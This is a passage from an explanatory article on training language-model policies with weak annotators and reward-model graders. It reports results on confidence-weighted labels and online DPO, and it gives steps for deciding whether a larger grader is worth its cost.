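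| Most confident 50% | 67.8 | 64.0 |
| Most confident 30% | 70.0 | 66.9 |
| All weak labels, weighted | 71.8 | 72.7 |

Weighting all the labels by confidence helped more than keeping only the most confident ones. It also doesn't require the developer to find the right cutoff, which varied between datasets.

The size of these gains is uncertain because each result comes from a single run and scores with human labels vary a lot between comparisons. On the combined HH-RLHF data, the smaller OPT policy trained with human labels scored 64.4 in the filtering experiment but 71.5 in another comparison, where it beat the same policy trained with weighted weak labels (69.9).

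A larger annotator added little. Agreement with human labels rose only from 62.5% with 0.5 billion parameters to 65.7% with 7 billion.

The method failed when the policy generated its own responses during training. A 3B policy trained by online DPO with a 0.5B annotator and confidence weights scored 55.1 on HH-RLHF and 46.2 on Reddit summaries, where it ended up worse than its starting model. With a public reward model of the same size as the annotator, the policy scored 85.3 and 66.9. The annotator therefore failed not because it was small but because it was trained only on the dataset's responses, and the policy's new ones were too different. The confidence weights couldn't correct this, because they are computed from the annotator's own scores. Xu and colleagues' measure is better suited to this case, since it estimates how far a pair is from the training data.

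### Choosing a grader

Before paying for a larger grader, a developer should look for a better one of the same size. The best 8B Skywork-V2 model beats the 70B INF-ORM on RewardBench 2 and costs about a ninth as much to run. For specialized prompts, an even smaller model, such as one of Pan's 400-million-parameter specialists, may be enough. If a more expensive grader still looks attractive, the following steps help a developer decide whether to pay for it.

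1. Count the calls. A 70B scalar grader can finish a one-off labeling job like the one above in less than a day on the equivalent of one GPU. Best-of-16 for a million user answers takes 16 million calls, or about 760 GPU-hours at 70B and 87 at 8B, and the bill keeps growing for as long as the product runs. For a judge, the count should include both orders of each pair.

2. Check whether the labels will be reused. The developer pays only once for offline pairs that serve several DPO runs, but scores from online training are of little use later, because they belong to responses that the next policy may no longer produce. An expensive judge is therefore easier to justify for offline labels.

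3. Consider how far training will push against the grader. In Ivison and colleagues' single pass of PPO, a 70B grader trained a policy barely better than a 13B one did, but a larger grader is worth more in long runs or with a weak KL penalty. If a short run is enough, the money may be better spent on more prompts or fresher responses.

4. Try both graders on the policy's own responses. A public benchmark is a poor substitute: the survey by Liu and colleagues cites rank correlations between −0.4 and 0.4 for RewardBench scores and best-of-n results. Scoring five responses to each of 300 prompts takes a 70B model only about four minutes of GPU time. Suppose the two graders pick a different best response on 20% of the prompts, and people who compare the two picks side with the larger grader 60% of the time. Switching graders then corrects 12% of the chosen responses and spoils 8%, a net gain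 of 4%. With only 60 such disagreements to judge, the 60% could easily be luck, so a close result calls for more prompts. The developer should also check how widely each grader spreads its scores within a prompt if the plan is to use a policy gradient.

5. If the trial favors the expensive grader, train one short run with each and compare the policies using people or a judge that is unrelated to either grader. For an 8B policy, the two runs cost little more than the labels, and they measure what the developer is paying for. If the difference is no larger than that between two runs with the same grader, the cheaper one is good enough.
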